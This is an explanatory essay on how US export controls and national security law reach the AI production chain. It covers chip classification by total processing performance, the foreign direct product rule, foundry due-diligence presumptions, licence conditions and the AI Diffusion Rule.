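# Export Controls and National Security Law as Instruments for Governing How AI Is Produced

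## How AI is produced and how export control law works

An export control requires a government's permission before a particular item, or an item meant for a particular use or user, goes to a foreign place or person. For decades, governments have controlled exports of weapons and of "dual-use" goods, such as machine tools or fast computers, which have both civilian and military uses. In October 2022 the United States applied export controls to the chips used to train and run artificial intelligence (AI), and both the United States and China have since added controls on other things that AI companies need. National security law also gives governments powers over foreign investment, public purchasing and suppliers.

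These powers reach AI because making it takes much more than software. A trained model comes at the end of a series of linked steps, the AI production chain, which runs from minerals and chipmaking machines through chips and data centres to the model itself. No country performs all the steps at the highest level, so the chain crosses many borders, and at each border an official can ask for a licence. (US official documents since September 2026 write "super intelligence", or "SI", where others write AI, though, as Stanciuc reported in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (2026), the order behind the change keeps the existing legal definition and exempts older rules, contracts and grants.)

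### The production chain

The supply chain starts with materials. Two Japanese companies, Shin-Etsu and Sumco, lead the market for the silicon wafers on which chips are built. Chipmakers and their suppliers also need small amounts of metals such as gallium, germanium and the rare earths. China refines nearly all of the world's gallium and most of its rare earths. Refining is the concentrated step. The ores are not especially scarce, but building a rival refinery takes years.

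Lithography machines project a circuit pattern onto the wafer with light, and other machines deposit thin films, etch them away and inspect the result, over hundreds of steps. *Explaining all the US semiconductor export controls*, a primer from early 2025, names the leading suppliers: ASML and ASM International in the Netherlands; Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States; and Nikon and Tokyo Electron in Japan. Only ASML sells extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which the makers of the most advanced chips need.

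Chip design is a separate business from chip manufacture. Nvidia, in California, designs most of the chips that train AI models but owns no factory. AMD and Google design alternatives, as does Huawei in China. All of them use specialised design software, a market led by two US companies, Synopsys and Cadence. Many Chinese designers make do with modified older versions, according to the same primer.

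TSMC in Taiwan fabricates chips for Nvidia and most of its rivals, and makes the great majority of the world's most advanced chips. Samsung in South Korea and Intel in the United States are some way behind. In 2023 SMIC, China's best-placed manufacturer, surprised observers by making a chip of the 7-nanometre generation for a Huawei phone. TSMC had started making chips of that generation in 2018, and makes them in far larger numbers.

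A processor for AI also needs very fast memory beside it. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all of this "high-bandwidth memory", which consists of stacked memory chips. The Chinese company CXMT is trying to catch up. Packaging firms then join the memory and processor on a common base, and TSMC also does much of the most demanding work at this stage.

Operators install the finished processors by the thousand in data centres, which also need land, cooling and a great deal of electricity. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) report in *Sovereign by necessity?* that the United States and China control about 90 per cent of the computing power for frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems, citing an index by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. The figure combines the two countries, so it is better evidence of how little the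 rest of the world has than of either country's share.

Many developers rent this computing power from cloud companies. The largest are Amazon, Microsoft and Google worldwide, and Alibaba in China. Renting matters for export control because the customer and the chips may be in different countries, with only data crossing the border.

Data work differs from the other steps in producing AI because a developer that loses one supplier can usually find another. Companies such as Scale AI and Surge AI pay people to write example answers, label images and rank a model's outputs, and much of this labour comes from countries such as Kenya, India and the Philippines. Data work also raises the most serious questions about pay and working conditions.

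The trained model comes last. It consists of an architecture and its weights, the numbers learned in training. The American companies OpenAI, Anthropic and Google make the strongest models that the public can use. Chinese companies, including Moonshot and Alibaba, now lead in open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the cost of training at the leading edge grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year, and conclude that only a handful of states can keep pace. But a finished model, unlike a lithography machine, is a file, so no supplier can take back its weights once they are public.

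Different countries therefore control the chokepoints in the supply chain. China controls the refining of some metals, the Netherlands one kind of chipmaking machine, Taiwan the best chip factories, South Korea most of the memory, and the United States chip design, design software and much of the cloud. An American official who wants to stop a Chinese company from making advanced chips has to consider what ASML, a Dutch company, and TSMC, a Taiwanese one, will do.

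### Chokepoints

A chokepoint is a step controlled by so few firms or states that they can stop those who depend on it by withholding access. The political scientists Farrell and Newman (2019) did much to popularize the idea in *Weaponized Interdependence*. They start by observing that connections in global economic networks are spread unevenly. Companies look for the cheapest and best-connected supplier or service, newcomers join the hubs that already have the most users, and the firms that run the hubs learn more from their position than anyone else does. Over time, most traffic comes to run through a few hubs. A government with legal authority over a hub can use it as an instrument of state power, even though nobody designed it for that purpose.

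A state with authority over a network hub can exploit it in two ways. The "chokepoint effect" is the power to limit or penalise others' use of the hub. The "panopticon effect", named after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which a single guard could observe every inmate, is the power to see what passes through it. Both effects depend on the hub being hard to bypass. Farrell and Newman distinguish them from market power, which comes from having many customers at home, and from one country's dependence on another's goods.

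Besides authority over a hub, the government needs domestic institutions that let it give orders to the firms there. Farrell and Newman's two case studies differ on this point. In financial messaging, which banks use to send one another payment instructions, the United States and its allies could watch the traffic and also expel a country. On the internet, the United States could watch the traffic but had no domestic institution for cutting others off.

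In their article, they mention supply chains only as a likely further case, based on what they call anecdotal evidence, so applying the theory to chips extends it. The theory fits chips fairly well. Officials can cut a buyer off by refusing a licence. They also learn from licence applications who wants which machine and for what purpose, and they can send inspectors to look at the machine after delivery.

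Farrell and Newman's argument is weakest on how long chokepoints last. Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, whose older account of interdependence they criticise, expected lopsided networks to even out as new suppliers filled the gaps. Farrell and Newman reply that established hubs are hard to displace, though they grant that networks may change in the longer run. Their reasoning mostly concerns companies that stay with a hub because leaving is costly. A state that has been cut off, or fears it will be, has much more reason to pay for an alternative, and China has spent heavily on one. How long a chokepoint remains effective once a state starts using it is an open empirical question, and the answer may well differ between lithography machines and memory chips.

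### From item to penalty

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces export controls on dual-use goods. It does so through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which are based on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA). According to BIS's *Steps for Using the EAR*, an exporter's duties depend on a few facts about the transaction. If a company in Texas has an order for AI servers from a firm in Shanghai, for example, its duties depend on what the servers are, where they are going, who will receive them and what the recipient will do with them. A fifth fact, what else the recipient does, mainly concerns support for weapons programmes.

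**The item.** The company looks for the servers on the Commerce Control List, which gives each entry an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). Advanced AI chips fall under ECCN 3A090, and computers that contain them fall under 4A090. Whether a chip is covered depends on its measured performance. The company classifies the servers itself. It may ask BIS for a ruling, which BIS must give, but if it misclassifies them it still needs any licence the rules require. Goods that are subject to the regulations but not listed go into a residual class, EAR99, and can mostly be exported without a licence. Some foreign-made goods are also subject to the regulations, if they contain enough controlled American content or were made using American technology. Published software and technology is mostly outside the regulations.

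Whether an export needs a licence depends partly on its destination. Each ECCN has one or more reasons for control, such as national security or regional stability. For most entries, the exporter checks those reasons against a Country Chart, and an X in the destination's cell means the shipment needs a licence. For AI chips, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote the destinations directly into the regulations. The 2022 requirement covered China, and BIS's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023) announced its extension to countries under a US arms embargo (Country Group D:5).

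**The user.** The Shanghai firm may itself be on the Entity List, the US list of foreign organisations to which exports need a licence that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) often refuses. A committee of four departments (Commerce, State, Defense and Energy) decides who goes on it. A firm can be listed through no act of its own, for example after a foreign government prevents American officials from checking on it. Under BIS's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), BIS moves to place such a firm on an Unverified List after 60 days, and a further 60-day process can lead to the Entity List.

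Even an ordinary item may need a licence because of what the buyer will do with it. Since October 2022, this has been true of many items bound for a supercomputer in China or a Chinese factory that makes advanced chips. Restrictions on users and uses can therefore apply to goods that are not on the Commerce Control List.

If a shipment needs a licence under any of these tests, the company first checks whether it qualifies for a licence exception, a standing permission for some class of shipment. If it doesn't, the company applies to BIS for a licence. BIS publishes in advance how it will review each kind of application. A "presumption of denial" means that the applicant should expect a refusal, while "case-by-case" review leaves the outcome open. In October 2022 BIS set a presumption of denial for most applications to send advanced AI chips to China.

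The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Penalties* gives the maximum criminal penalty for shipping without a required licence as 20 years in prison and a fine of $1 million per violation. The maximum civil penalty, as of January 2025, was $374,474 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. BIS can also bar the offender from taking part in any exports. For big companies, the "twice the value" clause matters most. Mondaq's *BIS's 2026 Enforcement Agenda Takes Shape* (2026) describes a February 2026 settlement in which Applied Materials and its Korean subsidiary agreed to pay about $252 million for unlawful exports of chipmaking equipment to China, the second-highest penalty BIS had ever imposed. The sum reflected the statutory maximum, which implies that the shipments were worth around $126 million.

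### October 2022

Before October 2022, American export controls on China's computing industry applied mainly when a sale involved a named organisation with ties to weapons or the military, or when the seller knew of a forbidden military or weapons use. The control list also included some very fast computers, but data-centre chips for commercial AI mostly went to China without much trouble.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) created two export control classification numbers (ECCNs), 3A090 and 4A090, and required a licence to send any item classified under them to anyone in China. BIS's main reasons were China's military modernisation, its development of nuclear weapons and missiles, and its surveillance of its own citizens. BIS wrote that China used advanced systems to improve "the speed and accuracy of its military decision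 making, planning, and logistics".

BIS needed a second argument to justify a control on civilian buyers. The Chinese government works to remove the barriers between civilian research and industry and the armed forces, a policy known as military-civil fusion. BIS argued that this makes it hard for American sellers and engineers to tell what a product is ultimately for, so a control that applies only when they know of a military purpose is much less effective. It therefore required Americans to get a licence before supporting the production of the most advanced chips in China, "even when the precise end use of such items cannot be determined". The new chip entries follow the same logic, and in effect they turn a control on weapons into a control on computing power in general. A Shanghai company that wants processors for a shopping assistant needs the same licence as a laboratory that simulates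 missile flight.

The second argument may not justify so broad a rule. The licence requirement covers a whole economy, but the specific evidence in the published text concerns 28 Chinese organisations already on the Entity List, including four that BIS linked to supercomputers believed to serve nuclear weapons work. BIS implies that a listed institute can easily get around the list by buying through an unlisted company, and reports of shell companies lend this some support. But this reasoning denies chips to harmless buyers because of what others in the country might do, which harms those buyers and the American firms that would have supplied them.

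BIS also moved quickly. It considered the matter too urgent to wait for public comment, so it brought the rule into force in stages between 7 and 21 October and accepted comments until December. This speed makes export controls attractive when an AI bill can take a legislature years.

### Who may have AI, and how AI is made

The October 2022 rule is a denial rule, meaning that it governs who may have a thing. It does not regulate how anyone builds AI. The Shanghai company faces the same presumption of denial whether it tests its models carefully or not at all, and a developer in Texas can buy the same chips without a licence, however careless it is. A conduct rule governs how people make or run AI, such as what testing they do, how they protect the weights from theft, how they treat the workers who label the data, and how much they pollute. The European Union's AI Act is an example. *The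 United States Regulates Artificial Intelligence with Export Controls* (The Regulatory Review, 2025) drew much the same contrast between European legislators, who sorted AI by the risk it poses, and American officials, who sorted buyers by country.

A rule about who may have chips can also make access depend on how buyers behave. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued a worldwide licensing scheme, since abandoned, that let buyers in a middle tier of countries obtain large numbers of American chips if they accepted commitments on security and use, including a promise not to use the chips for human-rights violations.

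American law may leave room for more of this. Congress set out the permitted purposes of export controls in ECRA, in Title 50 of the U.S. Code. Most concern weapons, terrorism and military advantage, but one is to carry out US foreign policy, "including the protection of human rights and the promotion of democracy". The text doesn't mention labour standards, the environment or the testing of AI models, though a government could argue that any of these is a foreign policy aim. It would also have to show that the control was necessary to further that policy significantly, and that it had weighed the effect on the American economy. Congress also cautioned that controls work best when several countries apply them together, and that one country's control works less well when buyers can easily find the item elsewhere.

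Governments built export controls and national security powers to keep technology from rivals. The question is whether they can also impose rules on how AI is made, covering safety testing, security, labour and human rights, across jurisdictions with no common regulator. They are an obvious tool to try because the supply chain has few suppliers and the licences, inspectors and penalties already exist. The main difficulty is that rules on conduct, unlike rules that simply deny supply, require a credible promise to supply those who comply. A buyer has no reason to change how it builds its models if it expects a refusal whatever it does, and little reason if it can get the chips elsewhere.

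## How chips are classified and how US law reaches foreign factories

Classifying an AI chip is mostly arithmetic. The main quantity is total processing performance (TPP), which measures how much calculation a chip could do each second at full speed:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS measures how many trillions of times per second a chip can perform the step that dominates AI work, multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a running total. Manufacturers count that step as two operations, which is why the formula includes a 2. Anyone can therefore calculate TPP from a data sheet by multiplying the listed operations per second, in trillions, by the number of bits in each operation. Chips run faster on shorter numbers, and the exporter must use whichever length gives the highest TPP. The exporter must also use the rate for "dense" arithmetic. Data sheets often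 feature a rate twice as high, which the chip reaches only when half the numbers are zero and can be skipped.

The second quantity is performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's silicon area in square millimetres, excluding silicon made with older, flat transistors. ECCN 3A090 combines both measures in the thresholds below, which date from October 2023 and are still in force.

| Entry | TPP | Performance density |
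|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 to below 4,800 | 1.6 to below 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to below 5.92 |

Covington's *U.S. Expands October 7, 2022 Export Controls Restrictions on Advanced Computing* (2023) explains that paragraph .a is mainly for the most powerful data-centre chips and paragraph .b for weaker ones that could still train large models. A chip not designed or marketed for data centres is exempt if its total processing performance (TPP) is below 4,800, according to the law-firm alert *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China's Acquisition of Semiconductor Equipment*.

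Nvidia's data sheet for the H100, its leading training chip of 2022, lists 1,979 trillion dense operations per second at 8 bits. The chip's TPP is therefore 1,979 × 8 = 15,832, more than three times the limit. Its silicon measures 814 square millimetres, so its density is 19.4. The B200, from the later Blackwell generation, performs about 4,500 trillion operations per second at 8 bits, for a TPP of about 36,000. It has two pieces of silicon of roughly 800 square millimetres each, so its density is about 22.5.

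Nvidia made the H20 for the Chinese market by disabling much of an H100. It performs 296 trillion operations per second at 8 bits, so its TPP is 2,368 and its density is 2.9. One line of 3A090.b starts at a TPP of 2,400 and the other at a density of 3.2. Nvidia must have designed the H20 to fall below both.

### Designing to the number

The October 2022 rule instead required a licence for China only if a chip scored 4,800 or more on essentially the same measure and could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. The second condition targeted data links because developers train large models on thousands of chips that constantly pass results to one another, so slow links ought to hold back the whole cluster.

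When BIS was drafting the rule, Nvidia's best chip was the A100, with a TPP of 4,992 and links of exactly 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia slowed the links to 400, left the rest of the chip much as it was, and sold the result in China as the A800. It then did the same to the H100 to make the H800. *Explaining all the US semiconductor export controls* notes that the H800 was otherwise very similar to the H100.

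| Chip | TPP | Density | Link speed (GB/s) | October 2022 rule | Thresholds since October 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 600 | licence | 3A090.a |
| A800 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 400 | no licence | 3A090.a |
| H100 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 900 | licence | 3A090.a |
| H800 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 400 | no licence | 3A090.a |
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 900 | not yet on sale | outside |
| B200 | 36,000 | about 22.5 | 1,800 | not yet on sale | 3A090.a |

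Slower links turned out to be a modest handicap. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported training its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s, with software written to make the most of the links. BIS had already found that chips outside the 2022 limits were nearly as good for training as those inside them, according to its *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). In October 2023 BIS dropped the link-speed condition, which brought the A800 and H800 under control on TPP alone.

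BIS added performance density at the same time, to close a workaround that had not yet become common. A designer could split one powerful processor into several small ones, each with a TPP below 4,800, for the buyer to join up again. Such small chips are dense, so the density thresholds cover them. But because density falls as area grows, a designer can meet the test by making a chip larger than it needs to be. The H20 meets it this way, with the full area of an H100 and about 15 per cent of its TPP. A chip half that size with the same TPP as the H20 would have had a density of 5.8 and needed a licence.

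Next, in December 2024, BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) brought stacks of high-bandwidth memory under control as 3A090.c. This hurt Chinese chip designers such as Huawei, which buy memory to put beside their own processors. The rule did not affect the H20, because memory already packaged with a processor is classified with the processor. Nvidia kept selling the H20 until April 2025, when the US government told the company by letter that it needed a licence for that chip and for any other with comparable memory or link speeds.

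### What the number leaves out

With the H20 letter, the US government in effect admitted that TPP leaves out how fast a chip reads memory. A chatbot produces its answer one word-fragment at a time, and for each fragment the chip has to read the model's weights from memory. If the weights take up 70 gigabytes, an H100, which reads 3,350 gigabytes per second, can make at most 48 passes a second, while an H20, which reads 4,000, can make 57. Operators serve many users in one pass, which makes arithmetic speed matter somewhat more and favours the H100. Still, the H20 can be faster than the H100 at generating text, one of the main commercial uses of AI, even though its TPP is less than a sixth of the H100's. Memory speed has mattered more over time because recent models reason at length before they answer and so spend far more of their computing on generating text.

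A second weakness is that the thresholds apply to single chips, so buyers can cluster weaker ones. A buyer who is denied an H100 can buy seven H20s instead, with a combined TPP of 16,576. The seven draw about four times as much power as the H100 and lose some of their capacity to coordination. The control therefore makes buyers spend more money and electricity, but a state or a large company can choose to do so. Dropping the link-speed condition made such clusters easier to build, since the H20 has the H100's full link speed of 900 gigabytes per second, more than twice that of the H800. BIS has begun to count TPP across a whole site, in its data-centre control of November 2026.

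The threshold BIS chose, a TPP of 4,800, was just below that of the A100, a chip from 2020. The B200's TPP is seven and a half times the threshold. Keeping the threshold fixed leaves Chinese buyers further behind each year, which may be what Washington wants, but it also restricts hardware not generally considered strategic. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card for video games, has a TPP of about 5,285, and Nvidia also made a slightly slower version of it for China. BIS had partly foreseen this problem. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* lists a notification procedure for a few high-end gaming chips among the 2023 changes.

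The formula has also become dated as developers have learned to use shorter and shorter numbers with little loss of quality. It multiplies operations per second by bit length, so a chip that does 9,000 trillion operations per second at 4 bits has the same TPP as one that does 4,500 trillion at 8. A given TPP therefore represents more useful work now than it did in 2022.

A chip's classification determines only which licence rules apply. Nvidia's H200 has the same TPP as the H100 and is still a 3A090.a chip, but since January 2026 officials have used case-by-case review for applications to sell it in China, under BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*.

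### American tools and foreign chips

TSMC makes nearly all of these chips in Taiwan, so these rules would have little effect if US law applied only within the United States. The foreign direct product rule extends US jurisdiction to some goods made abroad, based on the technology, software or tools used to make them.

Suppose a start-up in Penang, Malaysia, designs an AI processor with a TPP of 6,000 and has TSMC make it. No American company is involved in the sale, and the chip contains no American parts. Under the advanced computing version of the rule, set out in BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, the chip is still subject to the EAR if it meets two conditions, one about what it is and one about how it was made. It meets the first because its TPP puts it in 3A090.a. It meets the second if it is the direct product of certain American technology or software, such as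 controlled design software, or if it comes from a factory where a "major component" is itself a direct product of American technology. A major component is any equipment essential to production, including testing equipment.

The rule reaches TSMC in the second way, because its factories use machines from Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA. A single essential machine is enough, whether it comes from the United States or was built elsewhere, such as in Japan, from the specified American technology. In BIS's view, no one can make chips of the advanced generations without American technology, software and tools, so in practice every 3A090 chip in the world falls under the rule. The rule also has a destination condition, but it has had almost no effect since January 2025, when BIS extended it to any location worldwide.

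Like any exporter, TSMC must then work out whether the shipment needs a licence. Malaysia has been on the list of destinations that need a licence for such chips since 19 November 2026. A shipment to a German buyer would generally not need one unless the buyer's parent company were Chinese. To decide, TSMC needs the chip's true performance from the designer, the names of the buyer and end user, and the location of the buyer's ultimate parent. It may ask suppliers for a certificate stating that an item would be subject to the EAR if it went to certain places or users, though BIS warns that a certificate is only part of proper checking. The legal standard is "knowledge", which in these regulations includes awareness that something is highly probable, so a foundry can't protect itself by not asking. BIS can also write to a single company to tell it that its products are covered, but companies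 that have received no letter must still comply.

Violations carry the same penalties as any other unlicensed export. In April 2023 BIS fined the hard drive maker Seagate $300 million for supplying Huawei with more than seven million drives covered by an earlier version of the rule. Seagate had kept selling to Huawei after its main rivals stopped. For a foreign foundry, losing supplies is probably the greater threat. BIS could put the foundry on the Entity List or issue an order forbidding dealings with it, and an advanced factory would soon struggle without American spare parts and engineers. This is the chokepoint effect that Farrell and Newman described, with the tool supplier as the hub.

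By the same reasoning, the rule is weak against companies that the United States has already restricted. A processor that SMIC makes for Huawei in China, on American machines bought years ago, is also subject to US law, and in May 2025 BIS warned that anyone who used Huawei's Ascend chips risked a violation. But SMIC and Huawei are already on the Entity List, so the United States has little left to withhold from them, and claiming jurisdiction over their chips has little further practical effect inside China.

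The older route to jurisdiction over foreign goods is the de minimis rule, which depends on what a product contains. A foreign-made product is subject to the EAR if controlled American parts or software make up more than 25 per cent of its value, or more than 10 per cent if it is going to one of a few embargoed countries such as Iran. A $200,000 machine assembled in Malaysia with $40,000 of controlled American components has an American share of 20 per cent, so under this rule alone it could go freely to China but not to Iran. A manufacturer can avoid the rule by buying a few components elsewhere. The Penang processor has no American content, so it would fall below any threshold, but the foreign direct product rule still covers it. Avoiding that rule would mean replacing the tools in the factory, and nobody outside China is seriously trying to do that for advanced chips. BIS has also abolished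 the percentage thresholds for some items, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that the new data-centre control has no de minimis level.

### The foundry's presumption

These rules depend on a processor's TPP, which a foundry such as TSMC often doesn't know. The foundry receives a design file, but its contract may forbid it to analyse the file, and performance is hard to calculate from the file anyway. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule* explains that before 2025 foundries relied largely on the customer's own statement. BIS had given them one rule of thumb, which was to treat a product with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory as suspicious. BIS later concluded that chips with fewer transistors could exceed the 3A090 limits. It also worried that a customer could order silicon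 just under the count and have another company package it into something more powerful. In October 2024 the research firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei AI processor and found silicon made by TSMC, which by law should not have been supplying Huawei.

BIS responded in January 2025 by reversing the burden of proof. It now presumes that any logic chip of the 16/14-nanometre generation or better is a 3A090.a chip for data centres. The foundry or packager must get whatever licence such a chip would need unless it can overcome the presumption in one of three ways set out in the rule.

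The first depends on the designer. BIS published a list of 33 approved designers, including Nvidia, Apple and Qualcomm, and a foundry may accept their own classification of their chips. Other designers could count as "authorized" if they were headquartered in Taiwan or one of a group of mostly allied countries, had no Chinese parent, and agreed to give the foundry information about themselves, which the foundry passes to BIS every quarter. That status was meant to be temporary. BIS (2026) has given designers until 31 December 2026 to apply for full approval, after which an applicant keeps authorized status for 180 days.

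The other two depend on the number of transistors. If the foundry packaged the chip itself, outside China and the other embargoed countries, it could confirm that the finished product had fewer than 30 billion transistors. Or one of 24 approved packaging companies could confirm this. For chips without high-bandwidth memory, the limit is due to rise to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029. Few other limits in the chip rules have a built-in allowance for technical progress.

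BIS chose transistor count and manufacturing generation as criteria because the foundry and the packager can check both without trusting the customer, even though it knew that transistor count is a poor guide to AI performance. The approval scheme already makes a designer's access to factories depend partly on its conduct, since officials consider its compliance record and its ability to prevent misuse. But where BIS could not vet the designer, it relied on something a third party could count. This matters for whether export controls could enforce rules on conduct, because there is not yet a comparable measure of careful safety testing.

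In November 2026 BIS closed the counting routes to many designers. The Korean journalist 이 (2026) reports in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* that neither route is open if the designer or its ultimate parent is in China, Russia or another country in the groups BIS treats as a concern, or in Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. The aim is to stop Chinese-owned shell companies in South-East Asia from ordering AI chips in pieces, each below the transistor limit. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) describes the change as a way for the government to oversee companies that use advanced factories in third countries.

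The rules also burden harmless chips. If the start-up in Penang designed a modest processor for car cameras, with 8 billion transistors on a 12-nanometre process, an approved packager could until recently have cleared it with a signature. Now the designer needs approval from a committee in Washington, or its foundry needs a licence to send the chips home. A Chinese designer is worse off, because a company with a Chinese parent cannot be approved. Six of the approved packagers have their headquarters in South Korea, where 이 reports concern that they and Samsung's foundry will lose business from smaller designers.

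### Where a company's parent is

In October 2023 BIS added a headquarters test to its chip controls. Controlled chips now require a licence, whatever their destination, if the buyer or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country. BIS added the test because a Chinese company can set up a subsidiary in Singapore within days, and under a rule based only on destination, that subsidiary could buy chips like any other local firm. Under the new test, a data centre in Malaysia owned by a Beijing company is treated as Chinese.

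The test depends on where a firm has its head office, not on who owns its shares or where its founders came from. A firm with no parent company that moves its head office from Beijing to Singapore therefore appears to pass. In its November 2026 rule, BIS partly addresses this by telling exporters to check data-centre customers for direct and indirect Chinese ownership or control.

In mid-2026 officials in Washington disagreed about whether the headquarters test had been in force. The AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme of January 2025, had rewritten the paragraph of the regulations that contained the test. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the scheme, but it did not repeal the text or restore the old wording. Exporters' lawyers began to ask whether the test had lapsed too. According to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026),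 an anonymous memo titled "The floodgates have quietly opened" began to circulate in Washington on 29 May 2026. It alleged that Chinese companies could now buy the best American chips through subsidiaries abroad. Two days later, BIS said in guidance that these sales required a licence and had done so continuously since November 2023. Bloomberg then reported that some officials privately disagreed, and that the administration was arguing over whether companies had used the gap to ship Blackwell chips to Chinese-linked firms in Malaysia and Singapore.

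BIS has the stronger argument on the text. The AI Diffusion Rule required a licence for these chips worldwide, so the written regulations never allowed a Chinese subsidiary to buy them without one. But it was unclear how much of that text the government had promised not to enforce, and a broad reading of the May 2025 announcement was not absurd. Morrison Foerster, a law firm that advises exporters, also says it was unclear which parts of the scheme remained valid. The November 2026 rule formally repealed most of the scheme and restated the headquarters test, which settles the matter for future sales. It is still unclear what BIS will do about chips that companies shipped in the year before the guidance.

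## Licences and the conditions attached to them

Because officials can refuse an export licence, they can also negotiate conditions for granting it. Those conditions can govern what a foreign buyer does with its chips for years after the shipment.

### From filing to decision

Suppose the Shanghai firm wants 2,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips, installed in servers from the company in Texas. The Texas company applies through BIS's website, stating the ECCN, the quantity and price, every firm that will handle the servers, the end user and the intended use. Filing is free because Congress forbade BIS to charge for it. BIS estimates in its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) that the form takes 29.7 minutes, but most of the work is gathering the evidence to support it. For a sale this large, the buyer must also get a statement about the end user from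 China's Ministry of Commerce, so the Chinese government can delay an application before the US government sees it.

Under a 1995 executive order, BIS has nine days to decide an application, return it, or refer it to the Departments of Defense, State and Energy, which then have 30 days to make a recommendation. If the departments disagree, the case goes to the Operating Committee for Export Policy, whose chair, a Commerce official, decides after hearing the others. A department that disagrees with the decision can appeal to a committee of assistant secretaries, then to a board of cabinet members, and finally to the president. The whole process should take no more than 90 days, but cases can take much longer because the limit doesn't count time spent waiting for the applicant to answer questions or for American officials abroad to visit the buyer.

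The review standard determines whether the applicant or the government has to make the case. Under the October 2023 rules, an application to send AI chips to a buyer in Abu Dhabi with no Chinese parent had a presumption of approval, so officials were supposed to grant it unless they found a reason not to. An application to send H200 chips to a Shanghai firm no longer faces a presumption of denial, and officials review it case by case once the applicant has met a list of fixed conditions. These standards guide officials but bind them only loosely. In 2024, for example, Washington held up large orders for the Gulf despite the presumption of approval.

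If BIS intends to deny a licence, it gives the applicant its reasons and 20 days to respond. The applicant can appeal within the Commerce Department, but Congress has barred most court review. Congress also requires BIS to keep licensing information confidential in most cases, so outsiders seldom learn what terms a buyer accepted.

An approved licence covers only the transaction in the application and normally lasts four years. Officials can attach conditions, such as requiring the buyer not to resell the chips, to keep certain people or companies away from them, to report where it installed them, and to let inspectors count them. The exporter must pass the conditions on in writing to whoever has to obey them, and BIS can require the buyer's written acceptance. Breaking a condition is an export violation, just like shipping without a licence, and a foreign buyer that breaks one may be added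 to the Entity List. BIS can suspend or revoke the licence without notice. A licence condition is therefore a kind of regulation written for one firm, and it applies in places where Congress could not otherwise legislate. The firm has no public text to rely on and little protection if officials change their minds.

### Approving the buyer

Reviewing each shipment separately suits the sale of a machine tool better than sales to a data centre that buys chips every few months. Since 2007 BIS has offered an alternative called the validated end-user scheme. It approves a buyer once, and suppliers can then ship agreed items to that buyer without individual licences. In autumn 2024 BIS opened the scheme to data centres outside the arms-embargoed countries.

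An operator that wants this status must tell BIS who owns it, who its current and likely customers are, where its equipment comes from, how it secures its building and network, and how it will stop barred users from renting its chips. It must accept visits by American officials, and BIS may also ask the host government for assurances. After approval, the operator files regular reports on its chips and customers. A committee of several departments runs the scheme and must vote unanimously to admit an operator, but can remove one by majority vote.

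Validated status is better suited to imposing continuing duties than a single licence, because a growing data centre always needs the next delivery of chips. A buyer that already has all the chips it wants has little to fear from an inspector. The scheme's weakness is that good behaviour doesn't guarantee the status, which gives firms less reason to spend heavily on compliance. In August 2025 BIS announced that it would withdraw validated status from the Chinese factories of Samsung and SK Hynix, which had held it for years. BIS did not accuse either company of breaking the terms, and it later gave them annual permissions instead.

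### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration tried to turn this approach into a global system with the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which sorted countries into three tiers. The top tier consisted of the United States and 18 close allies, including Japan, Britain and Germany, where local companies could buy with few limits. The middle tier included India, Israel, Poland, the United Arab Emirates and most other countries. The bottom tier consisted of the arms-embargoed countries and Macau, which still faced a presumption of denial.

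Each middle-tier country had a cap of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, or about 49,900 H100s for all its ordinary buyers together. Small orders did not count towards the cap. Under a separate exception, one buyer could receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or roughly 1,700 H100s.

A company approved as a validated end user, either "universal" or "national", was exempt from the country cap. A company headquartered in a top-tier country could obtain universal status and build across the middle tier, provided it kept at least 75 per cent of its AI computing power in top-tier countries and no more than 7 per cent in any single country outside them. An American company also had to keep at least half in the United States. A company from the middle tier could apply for national status, one country at a time, with a ceiling that rose to about 5.06 billion TPP by the end of 2027. That is about 320,000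 H100s for one company in one country, more than six times what all the unapproved buyers there could share.

The difference was the reward for meeting the rule's standards. An approved operator had to satisfy the security requirements that the US government sets for cloud services holding its own sensitive unclassified data. It also had to control physical access, screen staff, vet customers and report to BIS, besides giving the human-rights undertaking. A government could double its country's cap by agreeing security arrangements with Washington. (The rule also put a licence requirement on the weights of the most capable closed models.)

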